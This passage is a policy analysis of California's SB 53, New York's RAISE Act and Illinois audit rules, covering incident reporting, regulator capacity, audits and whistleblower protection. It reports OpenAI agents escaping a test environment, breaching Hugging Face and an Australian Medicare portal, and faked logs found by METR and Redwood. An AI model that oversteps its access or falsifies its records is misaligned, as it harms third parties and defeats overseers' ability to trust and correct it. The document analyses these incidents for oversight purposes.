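### How quickly a developer must report

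If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it realized that the Hugging Face breach was its own, California's 15-day reporting period would have ended on 4 August. New York's 72-hour period would have ended on 23 July if the RAISE Act had been in effect.

OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, so it could easily have met both deadlines by sending it to the authorities. Both laws require a report to a particular office, so publishing the account on a website would not have been enough. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

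California's 15-day period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", but SB 53 does not say how much a developer must know before it has discovered one. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. A prosecutor could argue that the company should have recognized the problem then. The company could answer that it had discovered odd behaviour but not yet an incident within the legal definition. That reading would give a developer that investigates slowly more time to report.

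The New York State Senate dealt with this in the RAISE Act amendments, which start the 72 hours when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, even if it has not reached a formal conclusion. That wording will probably matter more than the shorter deadline when a company takes weeks to work out what its models did.

New York and California share a 24-hour reporting rule for imminent danger. It applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not require reports of dangerous events outside the four categories. Nothing known about the Hugging Face attack suggests an imminent danger to life.

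### What a report contains and who sees it

Even if OpenAI had been required to report, officials might not have learned much. The reporting form has to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but does not have to.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it should have anticipated the breach from earlier incidents, and what safeguards it would add before resuming tests. They want agencies to have the power to investigate, since officials often won't know what to ask until after an incident.

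The METR and Redwood analysis was much more detailed than the state's form, but OpenAI limited its scope. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and responded to the attack. An enforcement case would probably depend on those matters.

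The public would not have seen a report to the state in any case. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify such a limit, and the Legislature said that reports may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". New York also exempts its reports from public-records requests.

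The justification for keeping reports confidential is strong while an attack is under way or a software flaw remains open, since a published report could show other attackers what to do. It is weaker months later, when engineers have fixed the flaw, but the exemption has no time limit. Confidentiality may also encourage developers to report doubtful cases, because they can do so without bad publicity. But it also prevents outside experts from examining the reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that much of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face attack came from people outside government working from public facts.

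Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. In New York, the office that receives the reports must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Cal OES must also publish a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official schedule from California Agency Reports, lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. That report may contain very little if developers interpret the definition as narrowly as Cal OES did in August.

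The portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page accepts confidential reports from members of the public as well as from developers, so Hugging Face, as the victim, could presumably have reported the attack itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it doesn't have to review those from the public.

### The late notice to Australia

A second set of incidents shows how a developer might act when no law tells it whom to notify. In June 2026, OpenAI agents got into an Australian Medicare data portal that held private information, but did not access individuals' medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August, during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. It notified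 Medicare on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had sent its only notice to a generic government email address.

OpenAI apologized on 29 September. It said it had waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

SB 53 probably did not require a report of the Medicare breach. Nobody was physically hurt, and breaking into another organization's portal does not by itself involve deceiving the developer. If the breach had been reportable, California's deadline would have been around the end of August, so a notice on 10 September would have been late. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed within days of OpenAI discovering the breach. Wanting to give a full account would have been a poor excuse for missing either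 deadline, because both laws allow a developer to file a short report first and amend it later.

Still, a report would have gone to an office in Sacramento or New York. Neither law requires a developer to warn an organization attacked by its model, so Medicare might not have been told even if the developer had fully complied. Cal OES may send a report to the US government, but SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign governments.

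Without a legal test, OpenAI used its own criterion for disclosure. It decided that an incident involving the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet that criterion because the agents' activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may well have been a sensible decision, but nobody outside the company could check it or know how many other events OpenAI had classified the same way.

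### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

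The request addresses a real gap, but it may wrongly suggest that the attack fell outside SB 53's reporting duty because the models were unreleased or under test. That duty already applies to any frontier model, released or not, and the reporting form asks about internal use. In July, the obstacles to requiring a report were the need for physical injury or enormous damage and the uncertain conditions attached to deception. OpenAI's definition would remove both obstacles because it requires neither injury nor deception.

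On its face, that definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the one on the Medicare portal. It would not cover agents copying publicly accessible data without permission, as OpenAI's did with data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It would also leave out an escape that harmed no third party, unless the proposed rules on internal security covered it. The passage that Engadget quotes covers monitoring but not reporting, so a legislator drafting the amendment would have to add a duty to tell the state what the monitoring found.

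Some observers suspected that the request served OpenAI's own interests. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that makes AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that costly monitoring rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals. OpenAI had made a similar point to Newsom in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It had also begun to strengthen its own monitoring after the attack, so a legal requirement might cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. According to The Next Web's summary of his argument, Pranav Dixit of Business Insider saw a publicity benefit, because OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and take credit for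 holding them back.

These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show that the amendment would be bad. Kimura himself thought the rules might both favour OpenAI and be necessary. Legislators could also address much of the concern about smaller competitors by applying the new duty only to large frontier developers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who in February had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, found its professed support for the law "a little funny" but welcomed the specific proposal. He wrote that many policymakers were still unused to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release.

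OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it might be too late for changes that year. No amendment is known to have followed. New York may not need an amendment, since Morrison Foerster notes that the state's new office can add reporting requirements by rule. The office could try to require reports of attacks like the one on Hugging Face, though a developer might object that the legislature had already decided which incidents must be reported.

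## Who checks what developers report?

When a developer breaks its own safety framework, nearly all the evidence is on its own systems, including test results, activity logs and records of who approved the release. Outsiders see the framework and the transparency report, and officials also receive incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, but all of these come from the developer. To find out whether a report is false or incomplete, someone has to compare it with records that the company controls.

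SB 53 does little to preserve those records. A developer must keep the full text of anything it redacts from a published document, but the act gives no agency a right to read that text and does not require developers to keep their test results. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a non-binding compliance guide from late November 2026, recommends that companies keep evaluations, approvals and evidence for their public statements, which is sensible for a company that expects to defend itself.

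### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES coordinates California's response to major emergencies. Developers send it incident reports and internal-use summaries through a portal on the web page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The agency must review every incident report from a developer, but state law doesn't require anyone to read the summaries. The law does require Cal OES to set up a confidential channel for the summaries and to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know".

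It is also unclear whether Cal OES may pass a worrying internal-use summary to the Attorney General. SB 53 lets the agency send incident reports and employees' reports to other parts of government, but it does not list these summaries among the documents the agency may share. Cal OES could argue that a prosecutor has a need to know, and a developer could reply that the Legislature left the summaries out on purpose. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict this kind of sharing, because a summary may be the only sign of a dangerous model that the public has never used.

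Another weakness of the duty to send summaries is that it covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a reporting duty rewards a company for testing less if there are no minimum requirements for the assessment. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and then to follow that framework. But Cal OES can't notice that an assessment is missing unless it knows that one was due.

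If a report looks incomplete, Cal OES can ask the developer about it, but SB 53 does not require the developer to answer. The agency could also stop receiving some incident reports, because a developer that follows a federal rule designated as equivalent does not have to report incidents to California. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send its office a copy of any report they make to federal authorities.

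Cal OES would have few staff to do more. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), from March, lists the Governor's proposal to give the agency two positions and $618,000 a year to set up SB 53's two reporting channels. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53. The committee's staff recommended leaving both items open, so the final amounts may differ.

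Two people could carefully read a handful of incident reports, but they could not check the safety work of several companies that each employ many researchers. The agency has gained some expertise by hiring one of the Carnegie report's writers. Ziosi and her co-authors count how to sort incident information among the basic choices California has yet to settle, and say the state must also ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

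### New York's office and register

New York has put more money and people into the task. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services, administers the RAISE Act. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, joined in September 2026 as deputy director for the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Department staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on it, and the state promised more hires. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* notes that the state had not said how large the office would become, and puts the budget at $10.4 million for computer systems and staff. That is more than three times what California's Governor proposed for Cal OES and the Department of Justice together.

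New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to file, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). An unregistered developer may operate in New York only until that date.

The penalty is much milder than the prohibition suggests. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lets the office charge an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any fees it owes, after notice and a hearing. The section does not let the office shut a model down, so the state would need some other legal basis for an order to stop. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would proceed against companies that fail to register. Anyone can easily detect a well-known company's failure to register, because the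 office must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

The department divides the cost of New York's office among the large frontier developers "in pro rata shares", though the act does not say what the shares depend on. If five companies split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $2 million a year. California's proposed funding comes from the General Fund, where AI supervision competes with other state spending. New York's office has a steadier source of money, and the companies it supervises must pay.

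The office also has more control over the reports it receives. Large developers must send it a summary of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review. A developer in California that wants a different reasonable schedule only has to inform Cal OES, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the office to agree to the change. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, including the Attorney General, which avoids the doubt about sharing in California. New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, so the office will be able to send the summaries to specialists.

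New York can also ask questions. Each registered company must name a person responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office and other authorities, but the registration section does not require that person to answer them. The office could try to use its rulemaking authority to require more, for example by making each developer list every test its framework promises and the date it ran. It could also ask for more in the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". A company might object that a registration form is for names and addresses, and a court would then have to decide how far the office's powers extend.

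The state has also created the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University. The centre will bring together 80 experts to evaluate advanced AI systems independently, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). It will use the computers of Empire AI, a university consortium with about $500 million in public and private funding. Infobae reports that the centre will also help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. New York, unlike California, will therefore have people whose job includes reading these documents.

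The centre can test a released model much as any customer can. To test an unreleased model or read the developer's logs, it would need the developer's consent or a legal power that the act's reporting and registration sections do not provide. In the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois, by contrast, requires yearly outside audits from 2028. The developer chooses and hires the auditor, and presumably pays for the audit.

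The value of the audit depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor who reads only the published framework and system cards will learn little more than a careful journalist could. To check whether a test took place, the auditor needs the raw results and the logs that show when they were produced, and should be able to interview the staff who ran it. Checking incident reporting requires even more access, because the auditor has to search the records of ordinary operations for events the company never reported. A serious incident may appear in those records only as an odd log entry.

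The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, so customers, journalists and officials in other states can read at least part of it. A company could abuse the redactions to hide an embarrassing finding. But it would have a hard time justifying the redaction of a statement that it did not run a promised test, since that wouldn't reveal a trade secret or help an attacker.

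A bad audit report does not block a release, so its main use is as evidence. It would give the Illinois Attorney General a professional auditor's finding that the developer had departed from its framework, along with a description of the records that prove it. Knowing this, the company might fix the problem before the auditor arrived, so published reports would not show some of the benefit of audits.

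### California's two bills on auditors

California dropped outside audits from SB 53 before passing it, but the Legislature returned to the subject in 2026 with two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September. Its chief global affairs officer wrote that they had passed the Legislature and were on their way to Governor Newsom (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Later reports conflict over the signing dates, so anyone relying on either bill should first check its status in the Legislature's records.

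SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified, independent organizations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require auditors to register and meet standards of independence, transparency and accountability. The bills would help determine who is fit to do this work, a decision Illinois leaves largely to the developer.

As Lehane describes them, though, the two bills would give California approved assessors and a register of auditors, but would not require frontier developers to hire any of them. SB 53 already requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors. If a developer promised in its framework to use a designated assessor before every major release, the Attorney General could enforce that promise. A developer that wanted to avoid outside assessment could write a vaguer framework.

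OpenAI's endorsement also has limits. Lehane wrote that the company would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments, because federal officials could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. That argument is reasonable, since spies would want the results of biological-weapons tests that an assessor holds. Federal rules would also suit a company that would rather deal with one set of assessors than with several. But OpenAI has not opposed every state requirement, and said it supported independent audits in a bill under consideration in Massachusetts.

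### A skipped test in three states

Suppose a large frontier developer's framework says the company "will" test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company falls behind schedule, skips the test for one model and releases it, though nobody is hurt. The release is on 1 March 2028, when all three state laws are fully in force.

How soon anyone finds out about the skipped test depends first on the transparency report. If the report summarizes tests for cyberattacks and loss of control but leaves out biology, a careful reader could compare it with the framework and spot the gap on the day of release. If the developer instead writes that it "assessed catastrophic risks in line with our framework", the report looks complete. That false statement hides the skipped test and is itself a second violation of the law.

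California might never find out that a developer skipped a test. Skipping one is not a critical safety incident, so no incident report is due. The developer's next internal-use summary probably won't reveal it either, because that summary covers risks from the company's own use of its models and can properly omit a test meant for release. SB 53 does not make any official responsible for reading the transparency report. The Attorney General could use a subpoena, but he would first need a reason to suspect that this company had skipped this test. Otherwise, the state would have to learn of it from an employee who speaks up, a watchdog group that notices an inconsistency, or a disaster.

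New York has a better chance than California of catching a visible omission. DIGIT and the new centre are supposed to review frameworks, and a reviewer who knows what the company promised should notice when the report doesn't mention it. The office could write to the company's contact person within days, and it will receive the first-quarter summary by 30 April. If the developer lies in its transparency report and repeats the lie to the office, New York is in much the same position as California unless it has made a rule requiring proof.

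The centre could also test the released model. If the model gave expert help with a pathogen, this would show that it was dangerous and might lead officials to ask how it had passed the developer's tests. The result would not prove that the developer never ran those tests, because it could have run them badly or accepted the risk.

Illinois is the most likely of the three to uncover a concealed breach. A competent auditor would list the tests promised in the framework and ask for each one's results. The company would have to admit that it had no biology results, invent some, or persuade the auditor that another test was good enough. Inventing results is risky because the auditor can compare them with computer logs and question the people who supposedly ran the test. But an auditor who only samples the company's releases might pick a different model and miss the gap.

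Even a successful audit would come late. If it covered the calendar year, the auditor might report at the end of 2028 or early in 2029, when the model had been in use for at least ten months. If the developer used the same framework everywhere, the public version of the report would then give the attorneys general of California and New York a specific, documented lead on a violation of their own laws. Those states could therefore get much of the benefit of audits without requiring any, as long as Illinois keeps its rule and the finding is not redacted.

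### Whether auditors can be trusted to find breaches

The argument for audits is that an auditor can look at a developer's underlying records before anyone suspects a violation. A state agency with two employees cannot inspect every developer, and a watchdog group sees only what companies publish. Arnold and Llerena expect that governments will have to rely on outside auditors to some extent, and think auditors would be well placed to establish the facts after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

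Auditors depend on their clients. A developer can replace a strict auditor with a more agreeable one the following year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the contract a reason to be lenient. METR and Redwood Research accepted OpenAI's limits on their analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but still published the damaging finding about the faked logs. OpenAI's influence limited the questions the researchers could ask, but there is no sign that it changed their answers.

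A law can deal with part of this problem by setting the questions an auditor must answer. If an Illinois developer's framework promises certain safeguards, the developer can't properly exclude them from an audit of its compliance. Rules on independence, such as those in AB 1405, could limit an auditor's other business with the company. A state could go further by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the audit, much as New York already charges developers for the cost of its office. This would remove the auditor's reason to please the company, but it might give the auditor a reason to please the state.

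There may also be too few qualified auditors. Judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes knowledge of both biology and AI, and developers hire many of the people who have it. A member of the Carnegie report's advisory group, for example, has since moved to OpenAI. Auditors who hope to work for a developer may be as reluctant to offend it as those who hope to renew a contract with it.

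The shortage matters less for checking whether a promised test took place, which requires access and persistence more than rare scientific skill. An experienced compliance auditor could do it with some technical help. Judging whether the test was any good is much harder. Illinois has allowed nearly 18 months between the signing of SB 315 and the start of the audit duty, which is enough time to train people to check that tests took place, but probably not to judge their quality.

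Critics could also expect audits to become box-ticking, with auditors confirming that each required document exists and nobody checking whether the model is safe. Such an audit would be enough to catch the skipped test, because the breach is a missing step. It would achieve little when a framework promises only "appropriate" evaluations, and audits could even encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, for the same reason that penalties do.

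An auditor could counter this by reporting which promises are too vague to check. Customers and legislators would then learn from someone who had seen the developer's records that its framework committed it to very little, even if the developer had not broken the law. In New York, such a finding might also help the Attorney General argue that the framework was not detailed enough to comply.

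## Can employees bring violations to light?

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a developer's own staff are the most likely to know that it skipped a promised test. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that dangers can also appear long before a model's release, when only insiders are using it. SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects some of these insiders if they report a danger or a violation.

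### Who may report what, and to whom

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53. The employee may also report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The danger can come from any of the developer's general-purpose models, including those below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

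To be protected under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right. Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher had told the Attorney General in February 2026 that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. The law would probably have protected her even if a court later accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework.

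The report has to go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the act for not making clear whether it means California's Attorney General or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. There is little doubt about the first point, because SB 53 lets covered employees use the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The second is more serious, since an employee who took her evidence to a senator might have no protection.

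A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. Retaliation includes firing, demotion, cuts in pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable work, according to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026). The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, through workplace notices or a written notice every year.

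Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This could later help the Attorney General, because a company would struggle to claim that it made a false safety statement in good faith if its directors had already read a report contradicting that statement.

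### What a court can do about retaliation

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. This is a high standard for a civil case, and it helps the employee because the company holds most of the records about why it acted.

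If an employee wins her case, the court can award her lawyers' fees. It can also grant a temporary injunction while the case continues if she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, but it can't stop the company from disciplining or dismissing her for something unrelated.

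Government penalties for retaliation are small. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) cites SB 53's $1 million penalty when it warns employers that violations may be costly, but that penalty does not apply to retaliation. A developer that promised in its framework not to retaliate might owe the larger penalty for breaking that promise, which gives developers another reason to leave such promises out.

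### Where the protection stops

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, but the final version leaves contractors out, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. This matters because AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). SB 53 does not protect staff of outside evaluation firms either.

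Even an employee may not know whether she is covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition of "covered employee" could include everyone who works on information security, because the Labor Code counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. On a narrow reading, it might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. Until a court decides, an employee outside the safety team can't be sure that SB 53 protects her if she reports a danger. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that California could make up for much of the law's weakness through how it interprets the law. The Attorney General could start by publishing a broad reading of "covered employee", although a court would not have to follow it.

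The threshold for catastrophic risk also excludes many serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee's concern falls below it if she expects a model to cause 49 deaths in one incident, or hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. Most employees cannot estimate a new model's consequences that precisely, and someone unsure whether the danger she fears meets the threshold may say nothing.

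Vague frameworks create a similar problem for employees who report violations. If a company promised only "appropriate" testing, the employee has to argue that its testing was inappropriate, perhaps against the view of the company's own safety committee.

The internal channel also has weaknesses. An employee may use it if she reports in good faith, but she can sue over retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. The act does not forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and identifying her may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem. The act also does not define what makes a channel "reasonable". Before SB 53 passed, Transformer reported that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, whose job is to defend the company.

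Employees who report to the state also run some risk of being identified. Their reports, like incident reports, are exempt from public-records requests, but the Attorney General may pass them to other parts of government. He must consider certain risks before doing so, but not the risk of exposing the employee's identity.

### Three people who see the same breach

Suppose again that a developer skips a biological-weapons test that its framework promised, and then claims to have followed the framework. A risk evaluator knows because she was supposed to run the test. An infrastructure engineer knows because the computer logs contain no record of it. A contractor knows because the company hired him to help with the test and then cancelled the work. All three tell the Attorney General, and the company dismisses all three.

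The evaluator has the strongest position. Assessing these risks is her job, so she is a covered employee and can sue under SB 53's new chapter. She can also rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute.

Section 1102.5 protects the engineer too. It applies to employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, either to a government agency or to someone at work with authority over them or the power to investigate. She doesn't need to prove that she is a covered employee, and the company faces the same heavy burden of proof. Before SB 53, she would have had a much weaker case, because skipping a voluntary safety test was usually legal. SB 53 made developers' frameworks binding, so any of their employees can now report a breach as a violation of law.

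Neither statute protects the contractor. If he worked full-time for the developer for a long time, he could argue that he was really an employee, but a court would have to accept that before considering the retaliation. If a staffing company employed him, he might have a claim against that company, but winning it would not restore his work at the developer.

Now suppose the framework never promised a biology test and the company said nothing false about it. The model gives expert help with a pathogen, and the company releases it anyway. The evaluator can still report the danger under SB 53. The engineer probably can't rely on either statute, because section 1102.5 covers only violations of law and she may not be a covered employee under SB 53. The contractor remains unprotected. If any of the three went to a newspaper instead, SB 53 would not explicitly protect them, even in an emergency.

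### What employees have done so far

The best-known dispute predates SB 53. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

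SB 53 addresses part of that complaint. A covered employee can now report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law, and a developer can't use a contract to keep her from telling the Attorney General. But the chapter does not mention former employees, and it does not forbid agreements that stop people from criticizing a company in public, which Kokotajlo wanted to be free to do.

Most of those who spoke out in 2026 did so publicly, often as they resigned. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports two cases from February: Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned, warning that "the world is in peril". In September Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety* reports that his posts drew more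 than 100 million views. These criticisms were about the companies' direction, and an Attorney General could not easily use them to show that a company had violated its framework.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October might be more useful to an investigator. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches, so he should know what the company meant by its promises and how it checked them. But Robinson did not allege a particular violation in the passages quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He argued that companies needed to change their culture as well as their rules, and to hire safety experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

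Employees who raised concerns inside OpenAI had mixed results. The New York Times reported on 29 September that executives, to keep releases on schedule, had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If employees had sent those warnings through the anonymous channel and the warnings had met its conditions, OpenAI would have had to show them to its directors within the quarter.

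Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the company had told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

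OpenAI replied that an internal investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had disclosed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement at length. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reasons. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

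The case shows a gap in SB 53. All three worked on safety and were probably covered employees, but the act does not protect an employee for talking to METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, even though OpenAI had brought METR in. Korbak would have a better claim if he had told his managers about a specific and substantial danger and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. None of the three is known to have sued. Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude that they "could be next", and a court considering an injunction would have to consider that effect on staff.

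Sayidali and her co-authors describe an earlier case. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. SB 53's protection for reports of danger would probably not have helped her, because harm to children counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is on an enormous scale.

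It is hard to say how many people have used the official route, because employees' reports are confidential and the Attorney General's first yearly summary of those he has reviewed is not due until January 2027. The California Attorney General's November filing against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, quotes current and former employees in its opening on the danger of losing control of AI, but this is a general warning rather than inside evidence of a breach. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. An employee who knew which records existed could help a great deal. Under Section 1102.5, an employer may not stop staff from giving information or testimony to a public body's investigation if they have reasonable cause to believe that it discloses a violation,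 according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee bill analysis.

The summary will be anonymized and combined, so it may show how many employees came forward but not which companies they worked for. A low number would be hard to interpret, because employees may have seen no violations or been afraid to report what they saw.

### How other laws treat insiders

The contractor in the example would be better off in New York. The RAISE Act appears to leave whistleblowers to the state's general law, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as broader than section 1102.5. That law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger is to a single person and nobody has broken the law. The engineer could therefore report the dangerous model without having to show that she worked on safety.

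In Illinois, the yearly audit will give employees another person to tell about violations. An auditor who interviews an engineer might quickly learn something that no published document reveals. California's statutes would not clearly protect an employee who spoke to an auditor, because a private auditor is neither a public authority nor the employee's superior.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives. This would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where, the Institute for Law & AI notes, both spouses often work in AI and a company could punish one for what the other reported. The AI Office has its own tool for reporting violations of the AI Act. Weak safeguards can themselves violate the act, so an insider can report them even if the company never promised better ones.

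The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would close several gaps in California's protections. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. Sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses takes over.

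### What a reward would be worth

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill provides for payments to informants. Under federal law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays an informant 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in a successful case if the penalties exceed $1 million. The payment helps make up for the career an informant may lose.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would yield at most $100,000 to $300,000 for a single violation. If California also copied the SEC's minimum, the informant would receive nothing, because the penalty would have to exceed $1 million. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity. A 30 per cent share would match that sum only if the state won the maximum penalty for seven violations.

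A smaller reward might still persuade a former employee to report a violation, or pay for a lawyer to advise her before she decides. It could also attract weak tips to a state office with few people to read them, and some informants might wait for a violation to grow before reporting it. California could avoid such delays by paying more for early reports.

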